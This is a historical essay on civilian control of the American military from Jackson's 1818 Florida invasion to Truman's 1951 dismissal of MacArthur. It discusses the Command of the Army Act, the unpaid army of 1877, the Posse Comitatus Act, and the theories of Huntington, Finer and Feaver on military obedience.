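Andrew Jackson disobeyed more openly. In December 1817 the War Department sent him to fight the Seminoles, who were raiding Georgia from Spanish Florida and being raided in return. The government had authorised its commanders to pursue them across the border but not to attack Spanish forts. Jackson invaded in March 1818 with an army made up mostly of militia, volunteers and allied Creek warriors. He took the fort at St Marks, executed two British subjects he accused of helping the Seminoles, and in May captured Pensacola, the seat of the Spanish governor.

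Jackson said that President James Monroe had secretly approved the invasion, which Monroe denied. John C. Calhoun, the secretary of war, wanted to discipline Jackson. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, defended him and used the invasion to press Spain to sell Florida. Monroe gave the forts back and did not punish Jackson.

Congress took up the affair early in 1819. Henry Clay, the speaker of the House, warned his colleagues about republics that had indulged victorious generals, including Caesar and Cromwell. After nearly a month of debate, the House rejected every motion of censure. A Senate committee condemned Jackson's conduct, but the Senate never voted on its report. On 22 February, two weeks after the House votes, Spain signed a treaty giving up Florida. Congress halved the army in 1821, mainly to save money, and Jackson left it to become Florida's first American governor.

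Nobody stopped Jackson, who ended the campaign when he had taken what he wanted. There is no sign that he wanted to overthrow Monroe. Geography made his disobedience easier, because Washington was too far away to recall him in time and Spain was too weak to retaliate. If a general had seized a fort from a strong neighbour without permission, he might have started a ruinous war, and Congress would have had more reason to punish him. A country without strong enemies can more easily forgive disobedient generals, which is not obviously good for civilian control.

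Military glory still mattered in politics, even though the country was safe. Tocqueville believed that Jackson owed the presidency, which he won in 1828, entirely to his victory over the British at New Orleans in 1815. He called the victory an ordinary achievement that people remembered only because battles were so rare in America. But for a popular general, an election was a much safer route to power than a coup, and Taylor took the same route in 1848.

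### The Spanish American republics

Distance from the great powers was not enough to keep soldiers out of government in the new republics of Spanish America. Tocqueville himself raised this objection to the argument from distance. He wrote that nature had isolated the South Americans just as thoroughly, yet they kept standing armies and fought each other when they had no foreign enemy. Mexico had even borrowed the American federal constitution. He concluded that physical circumstances mattered less than laws, and laws much less than "manners", by which he meant a people's habits and beliefs.

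Armies in Mexico and Argentina overthrew governments during this period. Soldiers proclaimed Agustín de Iturbide emperor of Mexico in 1822, and army officers forced him out ten months later. In December 1828 General Juan Lavalle brought troops home from Argentina's war with Brazil and used them to overthrow the governor of Buenos Aires. In December 1845 General Mariano Paredes, whose army at San Luis Potosí was meant to face the Americans in Texas, marched it on Mexico City instead and removed the president.

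These cases show that an ocean alone does not stop an army from seizing power. They are weaker evidence against Hamilton's argument, because the last two follow the path he predicted for a divided continent. Neighbouring states quarrelled, a quarrel required an army, and a general turned that army on his own government. Mexico was also not isolated, since it bordered a dangerous neighbour, the United States, and was invaded by Spain in 1829 and attacked at its main port by France in 1838.

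But Hamilton's theory cannot explain Iturbide's rise and fall, which owed little to any foreign threat. Nor can it explain why the former British colonies stayed together until 1861 while Gran Colombia broke into three countries around 1830. As Tocqueville thought, the explanation must include institutions and habits as well as geography. Geography gave the Americans an advantage, but they could easily have lost it by separating.

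### War against Native nations

The army was small, but it was rarely at peace. MacGregor describes a republic that faced no threat of foreign invasion but had a serious security problem in the West, where settlers were moving onto Native land. After Native warriors destroyed an American army near the Wabash River in 1791, Congress enlarged the regular force, which grew from 718 men in 1789 to 3,813 in 1794. The Militia Act of 1792 left training to the states, and most of the militia stayed untrained. These early years fit poorly with Schake's view that the conflicts in the West favoured a weak federal army and a strong militia.

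Fighting inside the country pulled American troops away from the capital and seldom forced officers to take sides between groups of voters. Internal war is often thought to draw armies into politics, because soldiers who police their own country end up governing districts and judging civilians, and may decide that they could run the rest of it better. American officers did govern conquered territory, and they fought the Seminoles three times between 1817 and 1858. But most white citizens wanted the land, and the people defending it had no representatives in Congress.

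Hamilton had warned that people who live in a theatre of war suffer repeated violations of their rights. On the American frontier this happened above all to Native people, whom the army drove from their homes under lawful orders from elected governments. The founders' fear that a ruler would use soldiers against the people under his power came true for people the Constitution did not count as citizens. The army did not have to fight a large body of American voters until 1861.

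## Rival commanders and an unpaid army, 1861 to 1878

The Civil War removed most of the conditions that had kept the early army harmless. The war and its aftermath created the kind of conditions in which the founders had expected a republic to fall. On 1 May 1865 the Union had 1,034,064 volunteers under arms, or roughly 3,000 per 100,000 people, compared with 52 soldiers per 100,000 in 1860. Their commanders were national heroes, and politicians disagreed bitterly about how to govern the defeated South. Over the next twelve years the president and Congress fought for control of the army, a presidential election ended in dispute, and Congress left the soldiers without pay for months.

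### Generals who talked of dictators

George McClellan was 34 when he took command of the troops around Washington in July 1861, after the Union's defeat at Bull Run. He wrote to his wife that with one small success he could become "Dictator or anything else that might please me", but added that it would not please him and joked about his self-denial. The letter is quoted in *Abraham Lincoln and George B. McClellan*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom.

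The boast was private, but McClellan did think officers should have political weight. Friends of the Lincoln Collection's *Lincoln and McClellan* recounts his earlier view that in a national crisis trained officers would "hold the balance in our hands", and that the army should lean towards the conservative party. In July 1862 he gave President Abraham Lincoln a letter that advised him on the aims of the war and warned against forcible abolition of slavery. He admitted that the subject lay outside his official duties.

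Lincoln announced in September that he would free the slaves in rebel territory. McClellan disliked the policy, and in October he told his army that the remedy for political errors lay only in "the action of the people at the polls". With congressional elections weeks away, this looked like an appeal to voters against the president. But a general planning to seize power would probably not have told his troops that voting was the only remedy.

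Lincoln signed the order removing McClellan on 5 November. DocsTeach's *General Order 182 Relieving Major General George B. McClellan of Command* gives the reason as his failure to follow up the battle of Antietam, and adds that Lincoln had tolerated his insults only while he produced results. Two generals brought the order to his camp in Virginia late on 7 November, and he handed over command at once. His letters to his wife, reproduced by the Antietam Institute, describe sullen troops, grey-haired men in tears and his own perfect composure, though he is not the best witness to his own behavior. He went home to New Jersey, leaving a devoted army within a few days' march of the capital. When he ran against Lincoln for president in 1864, most of the soldiers who voted chose Lincoln, despite their earlier fondness for McClellan.

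In January 1863 Lincoln gave the same army to Joseph Hooker, although he had heard that Hooker thought both the army and the government needed a dictator. "Only those generals who gain successes, can set up dictators," Lincoln wrote to him (House Divided, *Letter to Joseph Hooker*). He asked Hooker for military success and said he would "risk the dictatorship". Lincoln was joking, but he was also seriously arguing that a general needs the prestige of victory before anyone will follow him against the government. Hooker lost his next major battle and was out of command by the end of June. Ulysses S. Grant and William T. Sherman did win, so the risk Lincoln had joked about was greatest in 1865.

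### A million men go home

The government disbanded the Union's volunteer army quickly after the Civil War. Scheips reports in *Darkness and Light*, a chapter of the army's official history, that the government had paid 800,963 volunteers and taken them home by 15 November 1865. A year later, 11,043 were still in service. The government could have discharged the whole force within three months, but it kept some troops to occupy the South and put pressure on a French army in Mexico.

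Grant, now the army's commanding general, wanted a permanent force of 80,000. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton and Congress refused, and in July 1866 Congress set a limit of 54,302. It cut the limit to 45,000 in 1869 and to 27,442 in 1876.

The volunteers had enlisted for a war and wanted to leave when it ended, so a general who wanted to seize the government would soon have had very few men to lead. This is the best evidence in the record for the citizen-soldier explanation. It also helped that the government could pay its soldiers, which Congress could not do in 1783.

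### The law that made Grant hard to remove

Andrew Johnson, a southern Democrat who became president after Lincoln's assassination, let the former Confederate states set up new governments on lenient terms. The Republicans who controlled Congress wanted the army to protect the freed slaves. By January 1866 there were only 61,800 soldiers in ten of those states, according to The Reconstruction Era's *How Many Union Soldiers Occupied the South During Reconstruction?*, and white southerners constantly harassed their officers. Scheips notes that some historians think this led Grant and the army to look to Congress rather than the president for protection.

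Johnson tried to benefit from Grant's popularity. Bunk's *What Trump Could Learn From Ulysses S. Grant*, an extract from Schake's book, describes how Johnson took Grant on a three-week political tour and sent him to the South to write a reassuring report. Grant complied, but repudiated the report when violence against Black citizens and Republicans grew.

On 2 March 1867 Congress passed three laws to take control of Reconstruction, the remaking of the southern states, from Johnson. The First Reconstruction Act put ten southern states under five military commanders. The Tenure of Office Act barred the president from removing senior officials without the Senate's consent, which protected Stanton, who sided with Congress.

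Congress put its most radical measure in the annual army funding law, *An Act making Appropriations for the Support of the Army*. One clause required the president and the secretary of war to issue all orders on military operations through the general of the army, whose headquarters had to be in Washington. The president could not remove, suspend or reassign that general without the Senate's approval, unless the general requested it. Any order that bypassed him was void, and an officer who knowingly obeyed one faced between two and twenty years in prison. Another section disbanded nine southern states' militias, which might have sided with President Johnson.

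Johnson vetoed the other two laws, and Congress overrode him. He signed the funding act under protest, because a veto would have left the army without money. In July Congress added that no district commander in the South was bound by the opinion of any civil officer. More than a third of the army was then on occupation duty, and Scheips reports that some historians regard these occupation troops as practically a separate army under Congress.

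Congress gave up one of the Constitution's safeguards against an ambitious general because it feared the president more. The general could keep his post as long as either the president or the Senate wanted him there.

### Stanton's office and Johnson's search for a general

In August 1867 Johnson suspended Stanton, which the Tenure of Office Act allowed while the Senate was in recess. Grant agreed to serve as acting secretary while remaining commanding general. When Johnson then removed Philip Sheridan, the commander in Louisiana and Texas, Grant objected in writing but carried out the order.

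In January 1868 the Senate refused to approve Stanton's suspension. Grant locked the office, gave the key to the adjutant general, and let Stanton return. If Grant had stayed, he could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for five years. Johnson accused him of breaking a promise either to keep the office so that the courts could test the law, or to return it in time for someone else to do so. The two men argued about this in letters that the newspapers printed.

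Johnson next proposed a new command in the East for Sherman, which American Heritage's *Grant Puts The Army In Its Place* describes as a force of perhaps 10,000 men near Baltimore that would answer directly to the White House. Grant and Sherman talked privately for hours, and Sherman then left for St Louis without taking the command. The article is tentative about what Johnson intended, and nobody recorded what Grant said. Sherman also had his own reasons to refuse, since he detested Washington politics and did not want to be set up as Grant's rival.

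On 21 February Johnson dismissed Stanton outright. Stanton barricaded himself in the War Department and stayed there for weeks. On 22 February Johnson summoned General William Emory, who commanded the troops in the capital, and told him that the law on orders was unconstitutional. Emory answered that officers had to follow it. Two days later the House impeached Johnson. Most of the articles concerned Stanton, but according to Wikipedia's *Command of Army Act*, the ninth accused Johnson of pressing Emory to take orders directly from him, and the eleventh repeated the charge. In May the Senate fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed to remove Johnson. Stanton left, Johnson served out his term, and in November the voters elected Grant president.

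### How much depended on Grant

Divided control did help in 1868. Emory could refuse the president without judging the political dispute himself, because he could cite a statute. Johnson could not quietly build a loyal command, and he had to fight openly for control of the War Department against a Senate that was defending its own powers, much as Madison had hoped.

The same division also produced the danger. An officer who took a direct order from Johnson that February risked prison under the new law, and one who refused it risked a court-martial if the law was invalid. No court had ruled on whether it was valid, and the Supreme Court did not declare the Tenure of Office Act unconstitutional until 1926. A norm of obeying civilians would not have helped officers choose, because the civilians were giving opposite instructions. The Claremont Review of Books remarks, in its review of Schake,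 that such quarrels usually set one civil-military faction against another, as this one did.

The law may not have prevented a seizure of power, because Johnson may not have wanted one. He never ordered troops against Congress, and he may have wanted only a court case. But the law would have denied him the use of the army if he had wanted it.

Much depended on Grant. Congress had given one popular officer a position nearly independent of the president and relied on him not to misuse it. If McClellan, who sympathized with Johnson's side, had held the post, the same clause would have given control of the army's orders to the president's ally. Sherman and Emory mattered too, because they also declined to help Johnson. Like Jackson and Taylor before him, Grant had an easier way to power, because he was the likely winner of an election only months away.

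### The election of 1876

Eight years later both parties claimed to have won the presidency. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, led the popular vote, but the result depended on disputed returns from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina, which all had Republican governments and federal troops. Grant, whose presidency was ending, told Congress that no soldiers had stood at the voting places. In a passage quoted in *Use of army civil power*, he said that small detachments in Florida and Louisiana had waited wherever violence seemed most likely. Republicans saw the troops as protection for Black voters, Democrats saw them as a means of keeping the president's allies in office, and both were partly right.

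Congress created a commission of fifteen, which voted eight to seven along party lines to give every disputed vote to the Republican, Rutherford B. Hayes. The Democrats accepted the result as part of a bargain, and in April 1877 Hayes withdrew the soldiers guarding the last Republican state governments in the South, which then collapsed. The army had no part in choosing the president. By then it had only about 24,000 men, most of them far away, and its commanding general was Sherman, who kept out of politics.

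### What control of money is supposed to do

The Democratic House had meanwhile turned to the army's funding. The idea that funding keeps an army obedient combines three different claims.

A president or general who knows that the army needs a new vote of funds every year or two will avoid provoking Congress, so the threat of withholding money may work without Congress carrying it out. That also makes its effect very hard to observe.

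Congress can attach a rule to an army funding bill, as it did in 1867, so that the president must accept the rule or leave the army without funds. This works only if the president wants the army paid lawfully and Congress can agree on what to demand.

Story made the boldest claim, that Congress can dissolve an army by refusing to fund it. The Treasury would stop paying the soldiers, and they would go home. This works only if Treasury officials refuse a president who demands the money and the army has no other income, such as the private revenue that James II used. The soldiers, who are armed, must also leave rather than take what they need.

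### The army that worked without pay

Early in 1877 the House passed an army funding bill that forbade using troops to support either side in Louisiana's dispute over its government, or in similar disputes elsewhere. The Republican Senate refused to accept the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* reports that the session ended in March with no army funding. House Democrats also wanted to shrink the army to 17,000 men and then to 15,000, according to History News Network's *1877*.

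The army's money ran out on 30 June. Hayes explained in his *Special Session Message* of 15 October that the laws that fixed the army's size and entitled soldiers to pay were still in force, but the Constitution and a separate statute prevented the Treasury from paying them without an appropriation.

The army could still contract for food and clothing, so enlisted men did not starve. Officers had to buy their own necessities, and many borrowed against their future pay at ruinous rates. A Louisiana bank lent to them without interest, and a San Francisco hotel let travelling officers stay free. That year, unpaid troops spent four months chasing the Nez Perce, a Native people resisting removal to a reservation, across Oregon, Idaho and Montana.

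In July a railway strike spread to a dozen or more states, and Hayes sent regulars to the cities. The army took the available men from nearly every post in its eastern division. Scheips records that the regulars lost no soldiers and killed no civilians. The troops followed orders even though they had gone unpaid for weeks and were facing crowds of workers angry about wages.

Hayes told Congress that the soldiers had served "without complaint". He was asking for $32.4 million on their behalf, so he had reason to flatter them, but their conduct in the strike supports his claim. The House gave way in November because voters had objected and Texas Democrats wanted more cavalry on the Mexican border. Congress funded 25,000 men and put no restriction on their use.

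The Treasury's part of the mechanism worked, since Hayes did not try to pay the troops without Congress. The rest of Story's prediction failed, at least over four and a half months, because the army neither turned on Congress nor dissolved. Making the money conditional achieved nothing in 1877, because the public needed the army and blamed the House for the army's distress. It is impossible to tell whether the threat of withholding money worked. Hayes withdrew the troops from the southern statehouses after the House had refused the money, but the bargain over his election would have led him to do that anyway.

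### 1783 and 1877 compared

| | 1783 | 1877 |
|---|---|---|
| Why there was no pay | Congress could not tax | The two houses disagreed about how the president might use the army |
| Chance of getting it later | Doubtful | Good, because the law fixed the pay and the Treasury had revenue |
| What the soldiers expected next | Discharge | More service |
| Where they were | Gathered at Newburgh and around Philadelphia | Spread across the frontier and the strike-hit cities |
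| What they did | Officers threatened Congress, and soldiers later besieged it | Officers borrowed money, and the troops kept working |

The most likely explanation for the difference is that a soldier in 1877 could expect his back pay if he waited. A soldier who went home in 1783 might never be paid, and he would lose his only means of pressing for the money when he gave up his musket. The Constitution deserves some of the credit, since the power to tax made the later promise believable. But the two cases differ in too many ways to establish how much the Constitution or better discipline contributed.

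The Philadelphia mutiny also contradicts Story's argument. Lack of money kept that army together instead of dissolving it, because the men would not leave until somebody paid them. The mass demobilisation of 1865, with full pay, went smoothly. A legislature that wants to disband an army should probably expect to pay it off, and cutting off funds without warning may be the most dangerous way to try.

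### The Posse Comitatus Act

In 1878 the House tried again. A *posse comitatus* is the group of people a sheriff or marshal may summon to help enforce the law. In 1854 the attorney general, Caleb Cushing, had ruled that it included soldiers, a doctrine that grew out of efforts to return escaped slaves to their owners. Two years later opponents of slavery tried and failed to use an army funding bill to stop troops from enforcing the proslavery laws of Kansas. Southern Democrats now used an army funding bill for the opposite purpose.

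Their clause made it a crime to use the army to enforce the laws, as a posse or otherwise. The Senate wanted an exception for any power the Constitution gave the president, stated or implied. The final text excepted only cases "expressly authorized" by the Constitution or by an act of Congress, and each house's negotiators told their colleagues that their own side had won. Hayes signed it in June 1878 as part of the army's funding bill. Making the money conditional on the rule eventually worked, once the Senate was willing to accept the rule.

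According to Bunk's *Can President Trump Legally Send Troops to the Border?*, Southern Democrats wanted the clause to keep soldiers from coming back to protect Black citizens and their votes. Supporters of the clause quoted the founders on standing armies, and the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *What is the Posse Comitatus Act?* likewise connects it with the fear aroused by the huge Civil War army. That fear was real, but it explains the timing poorly because the army had shrunk to about a fortieth of its wartime size by 1878, so the motive Bunk gives is more convincing.

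That protection had sometimes worked. In 1871 Grant used troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina, and the authorities arrested hundreds of suspects. In September 1874 a white paramilitary force fought in the streets of New Orleans and drove Louisiana's Republican governor from office, which came much closer to a seizure of power than anything the army did in these years. Federal soldiers restored the governor within days.

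A year later Adelbert Ames, the governor of Mississippi, asked Grant for help against armed groups that were murdering their opponents before an election. Grant had the legal authority to act (Villanueva et al., 2026, *American Troops at the Polls*), but he held back, and the Democrats took the state.

The act left the president with the power to intervene. Within days the army issued a list of nearly twenty statutory exceptions, including laws on insurrection and civil rights. President Dwight Eisenhower relied on one of them in 1957 when he sent troops to enforce school integration in Little Rock, Arkansas. In the decades between, the southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens, and no president sent the army to stop them.

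## The professional officer corps and the norm of obedience, 1881 to 1951

Grant and Sherman kept the army out of the disputes of 1868 and 1877, although no school had taught them to. Between 1881 and 1951 the army's generals acquired schools, examinations and a code of their own, which should have made them more reliable if professional norms restrained the army. But the most serious challenges to civilian authority in those years came from Douglas MacArthur, who graduated first in his West Point class in 1903 and rose to the top of the new profession.

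### How soldiering became a profession

Officers in the early republic were openly partisan. *Political Participation and the United States Army Officer Corps* (Crean, 2012) describes an 1801 list on which the War Department's chief clerk noted the political affiliations of all 256 army officers, to help decide which 86 to discharge. Winfield Scott ran for president in 1852 while on active duty, and he still commanded the army after he lost. Many officers supported him, partly because his departure would have opened a chain of promotions.

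Crean credits Sherman, Emory Upton and Elihu Root with ending this. By 1874 Secretary of War William Belknap had taken over so many of Sherman's powers that Sherman moved his headquarters to St Louis with a staff of three. In 1881 Sherman founded a school for infantry and cavalry officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. He asked General Philip Sheridan to keep Congress from legislating on the school, because he feared it would become political, as he thought West Point had. It began by teaching lieutenants basic skills, and the U.S. Army traces its present staff college to this school.

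Upton, who had commanded a division in the Civil War in his twenties, toured the armies of Asia and Europe in 1875 and 1876. He came home admiring Prussia, which had a general staff to plan its wars, advanced schools for senior officers and promotion by merit. Congress rejected a reform bill along these lines, partly because politicians feared losing control of the army. They had reason to, since Upton also admired the Prussian army's freedom from civilian control. He killed himself in 1881, but cadets kept reading his books. In 1892 General John Schofield told West Point's graduates to follow political questions but keep out of party politics.

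The confused mobilisation for the war with Spain in 1898 revived the cause of army reform. Root, who became secretary of war the next year, founded the Army War College in 1901. In 1903 he persuaded Congress to replace the commanding general with a chief of staff, who ran a general staff copied from the Prussian one but served under the civilian secretary. This largely settled the dispute over who was in charge, which had set Sherman against Belknap.

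Promotion changed more slowly. From 1890 officers below the rank of major had to pass an examination to be promoted, but advancement up to colonel still went mostly by seniority. The seniority system frustrated talented men, but it also meant that a captain gained little by pleasing a politician. In 1947 Congress adopted a system in which boards of officers select whom to promote, and the services discharge officers whom the boards repeatedly pass over.

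Many officers also stopped voting. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *The Nonpartisan Military*, counts this nonpartisan attitude among the great barriers to military intervention in politics. According to the Hoover Institution, General George Marshall declined to vote because he feared it would compromise his "professional independence and judgment". DVIDS's *Why Civilian Control of the Military?* gives Dwight Eisenhower as another example.

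Officers' habit of not voting is weaker evidence of a taboo on politics than it looks, because an officer posted far from home may have had no practical way to vote. Crean notes that most states repealed their absentee voting laws for soldiers after the Civil War, and Texas barred soldiers from voting altogether. The taboo also had conspicuous exceptions, such as General Leonard Wood, who sought the Republican nomination for president in 1920 without leaving the army.

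### Obedience before the schools

The army had already obeyed civilians for almost a century when Sherman opened his school, so professional training cannot have been necessary for obedience. *The Army Officer and the Constitution* (Coffman, 1987) argues that American officers had always accepted civilian supremacy almost by instinct. They had inherited the idea from England, and the officers at Newburgh were citizens serving temporarily as soldiers, with working political institutions around them.

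As a sign of this acceptance, Coffman points out that from 1790 to 1861 the officer's oath did not mention the Constitution, apparently because Congress thought a promise to support it was unnecessary. This is thin evidence, because the omission reflects what legislators assumed, not what officers believed. West Point barely taught the Constitution either. In 1861, 28.2 per cent of the army's officers left to join the Confederacy, and Coffman finds that most chose out of attachment to home rather than constitutional argument.

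If Coffman is right, the officers' restraint came from the society that produced them, and the schools at most reinforced it. The argument in the 1950s and 1960s was largely about whether an officer corps should stay close to that society or apart from it.

### Huntington and Janowitz

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the best-known argument for keeping officers apart from politics in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He defined a profession by its expertise, its responsibility to society and its corporateness, meaning that its members form a body with its own standards. He counted officers as professionals, but not enlisted men, because officers were experts in the "management of violence".

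Huntington favored what he called objective control, which secures obedience by giving professional officers authority over military matters and keeping them out of politics. Civilians decide whether to fight and for what, and officers decide how to conduct operations. He thought that officers who spend their careers mastering war come to see politics as outside their job, and so will carry out the wishes of any civilian group that holds legitimate authority.

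Under subjective control, by contrast, civilians make the army safe by making it more like themselves, for instance by filling it with their supporters or spreading their ideology in it. Huntington objected that civilians are never a single group, so in practice one party, class or branch of government wins the army's loyalty at the expense of the others, and officers gain a stake in the contest. Congress did something similar in 1867, when it protected Grant from a president it distrusted.

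Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, places Huntington in an older debate over who should lead American armies. Upton wanted full-time professionals. General John McAuley Palmer argued during the Second World War that giving professionals a monopoly of command would create the army the founders feared, and he wanted to rely on citizen-soldiers instead. Huntington sided with Upton and thought a good officer had to live apart from liberal society. The professional and citizen-soldier explanations for the absence of coups therefore imply opposite policies, keeping the military apart from civilians or keeping it close to them.

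In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued for closeness between officers and civilian society. He thought the line between war and peace was fading, and that armies were becoming more like police forces, using limited force for political ends. Officers doing such work had to understand politics. He expected them to obey because they shared the values of the society they served, and because education and a code of military honour had taught them to. In practice, Janowitz's officers could discuss policy freely but still had to avoid party politics.

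### Finer's objection

The British political scientist Samuel Finer replied to Huntington in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professionalism may itself push officers into politics. They may come to see themselves as servants of the nation and distinguish its lasting interests from the wishes of the government in office. They may conclude that only they can judge how large the army should be or which wars it can win. They may also resent orders to act against their own countrymen.

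German and Japanese officers were among the most highly trained in the world, and both intervened in politics. Young Japanese officers killed the prime minister in 1932 and occupied central Tokyo in 1936. Chile's officers had a reputation for professional restraint before they overthrew their president in 1973.

Finer concluded that officers must also believe in civilian supremacy as a principle. Skill in war does not give them that belief, and a shared identity may weaken it. This seems right, so a specific belief about who may give orders has to explain American restraint. An army could hold that belief without much professionalism, or be highly professional and lack it.

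### Feaver's game

In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Peter Feaver (1996) found neither Huntington's model nor Janowitz's attractive after the Cold War, and in *Armed Servants* (2003) he proposed agency theory instead. Agency theory analyzes how a superior, the principal, delegates work to a subordinate, the agent, whose aims may differ and whose conduct the principal can only partly see. An officer "works" by doing what civilians want in the way they want it, and "shirks" by pursuing other aims, however energetically. Exaggerating the cost of an unwelcome mission is shirking, and a coup is the extreme case.

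Civilians can watch officers through inspections, hearings, the press and rival services. They can punish them with closer supervision, smaller budgets, dismissal or court-martial. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that an officer obeys when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that civilians detect and punish disobedience, *C* is the cost of the punishment to the officer, and *G* is the gain from disobeying. Suppose an officer is tempted to leak a secret report to stop a budget cut. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

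| Situation | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose oversight | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10 | Leaks |
| Close oversight | 30% | 60 | 18 | 10 | Obeys |
| Close oversight, but civilians punish only half of those they catch | 15% | 60 | 9 | 10 | Leaks |
| Loose oversight, but leaking would shame the officer | 10% | 60 | 6 | 2 | Obeys |

The third row reflects Feaver's main addition to the economists' version, which is that civilians may not dare to punish a popular general even after detecting his disobedience. The economists' version usually assumes that punishment follows detection. The last row shows how the theory accounts for norms. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether the model suits African states, explains that Feaver treats honour as one of the officer's preferences, so shame reduces what the officer gains by disobeying.

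A successful plotter removes the people who would have punished him, so the condition fits a coup less neatly. Let *s* be the chance of success and *V* the value of winning. An officer stays loyal when (1 − *s*) × *C* > *s* × *V*. If *C* is 1,000 and *V* is 300, he joins a plot with an 80 per cent chance of success, since 200 is less than 240, but refuses one with a 70 per cent chance, since 300 is more than 210. The chance of success depends largely on how many other officers will refuse, so the threat of punishment deters an officer only if he expects his colleagues to stay loyal.

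Feaver partly concedes this, writing that the power to punish rests on the military's willingness to accept punishment, which exists in the United States but not everywhere. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic and argues that weak governments can borrow that power from regional bodies such as the African Union. Neither answer explains why American officers were willing to accept punishment. Feaver designed his theory to explain leaks, delays and padded estimates in an army that already accepts civilian rule, and it explains those well.

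American officers also answer to both Congress and the president. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, argues that this gives the service chiefs room to manoeuvre, because Congress may reward what the president would punish. He also uses an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people at each of ten levels of a hierarchy carry out 90 per cent of their orders, so that only about 35 per cent of what the person at the top wants gets done at the bottom (0.9¹⁰). Wood is concerned with a president trying to control the services, but a general giving illegal orders would face more disobedience. If people at each level carried out 70 per cent of their orders, less than 3 per cent of what the general wanted would get done.

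### The Bonus Army, 1932

In the summer of 1932 perhaps 20,000 unemployed veterans of the First World War camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus that Congress had promised them for 1945. On 28 July police fatally shot two of them during an eviction near the Capitol, and President Herbert Hoover called in the army. MacArthur, by then chief of staff, led about 600 soldiers in person. They drove the veterans from the area with cavalry, tanks and tear gas.

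Hoover had sent word that the troops should not cross the Anacostia River to the main camp, where many veterans lived with their families. MacArthur crossed anyway, and the camp burned. Eisenhower, then his aide, recalled that MacArthur had refused to be bothered with new orders, though some historians doubt that the message reached him in time. MacArthur told reporters that the crowd had been driven by "the essence of revolution" and that the government would have been in serious danger within another week.

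If MacArthur did ignore the order, he acted on his own view of what the nation's safety required, much as Finer feared, and he shirked in Feaver's sense by doing more than the president wanted. Hoover took public responsibility and did not punish him, and Franklin Roosevelt kept him on as chief of staff until 1935.

The soldiers used gas and bayonets against men who had served in the same army fourteen years earlier, and no unit refused. Professional discipline outweighed any sympathy they felt for the former citizen-soldiers, and it would serve a lawless president equally well.

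### The plot Smedley Butler reported, 1934

Smedley Butler, a retired Marine major general, told a House committee in November 1934 that a bond salesman named Gerald MacGuire had invited him to lead half a million veterans to Washington. Butler said wealthy businessmen would pay for the plan, and Roosevelt would remain as a figurehead while a new "secretary of general affairs" ran the government. MacGuire denied the allegations.

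The committee reported in February 1935 that it had confirmed most of Butler's account and that people had discussed such a plan. It had only Butler's word for MacGuire's proposal, though it thought MacGuire's letters to his employer supported Butler. Prosecutors charged nobody, much of the press treated the story as a joke, and historians generally doubt that the plan got beyond talk. The plan would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's rules.

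According to Butler, MacGuire wanted a famous general and a crowd of veterans, and did not try to recruit serving officers. He may have thought they would not listen, but a few conversations with Butler, who had already retired, are very little evidence of what they would have done.

Butler is an awkward case for Huntington because his belief in elected government did not depend on staying out of politics. He was among the most politically outspoken officers of his time. The navy had arrested him in 1931 for insulting Benito Mussolini in a speech, and in 1932 he had visited the Bonus Army's camp to encourage the veterans. He still refused the offer and reported it.

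### Truman removes MacArthur, 1951

In 1951 MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and wanted to extend the war to China, while President Harry Truman wanted to keep it limited. In December 1950 Truman had ordered officials and commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington. In March 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told MacArthur that Truman was about to propose talks. MacArthur then publicly threatened China with a wider war, which wrecked the proposal. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House, Joseph Martin, read out a letter in which MacArthur endorsed Martin's criticism of Truman's strategy.

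The Joint Chiefs had been slow to confront MacArthur. General Matthew Ridgway later recalled asking General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, in December 1950 why the chiefs did not give MacArthur orders. Vandenberg replied that MacArthur would not obey them. But when Truman asked their opinion the following April, the chiefs agreed unanimously that MacArthur should be removed. They cited his lack of sympathy with a limited war, his failure to clear his statements, and the need for civilians to control the military. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Marshall and Eisenhower also backed Truman, while Republicans in Congress backed MacArthur.

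Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that Truman's dismissal of MacArthur went out on 11 April as a rare top-priority message. Crowds burned Truman in effigy. Gallup found about two-thirds of Americans against the decision and about a quarter in favour, and MacArthur came home to enormous parades and an invitation to address Congress. Support for him faded during Senate hearings in May and June, when Marshall and the chiefs each testified against widening the war. Stout notes that historians and the public later came to think Truman was right.

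MacArthur gave up his command at once. In July he told the Massachusetts legislature that the idea that soldiers owe their first loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the executive branch", rather than to the country and its Constitution, was new and dangerous. Finer described almost exactly this reasoning eleven years later. MacArthur expressed it in speeches and hoped for the 1952 Republican nomination, which went to Eisenhower.

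Truman's dismissal of MacArthur in 1951 is good evidence that a president could remove a far more popular general and have the general's colleagues enforce the decision. It is weaker evidence that the norm of obedience was the reason, because other factors favoured the same outcome. MacArthur was in Tokyo, thousands of miles from the capital, and might have won power through an election. The Joint Chiefs also disagreed with his strategy because they feared that a war with China would leave Europe exposed. A better test would be a chief who agreed with MacArthur about China and still advised Truman to remove him.

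Presidents do not always punish open resistance. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who obstructed Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly and kept his post. In Feaver's account, the chance of punishment depends partly on how much it would hurt the president.

### The modern attack on Huntington

Kori Schake told the historian Lawrence Freedman in an interview that she hates Huntington's book (Freedman 2025, *The State and the Soldier*). She thinks good strategy needs generals who understand politics and civilians who understand war. Huntington regarded the Second World War as a failure of civil-military relations, although soldiers and civilians had never worked together more closely and the country won. Her main complaint is that he never deals with praetorianism, in which a military comes to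 think itself better than the civilians in charge. An officer corps that lives apart and prides itself on its separate values seems likely to develop that attitude.

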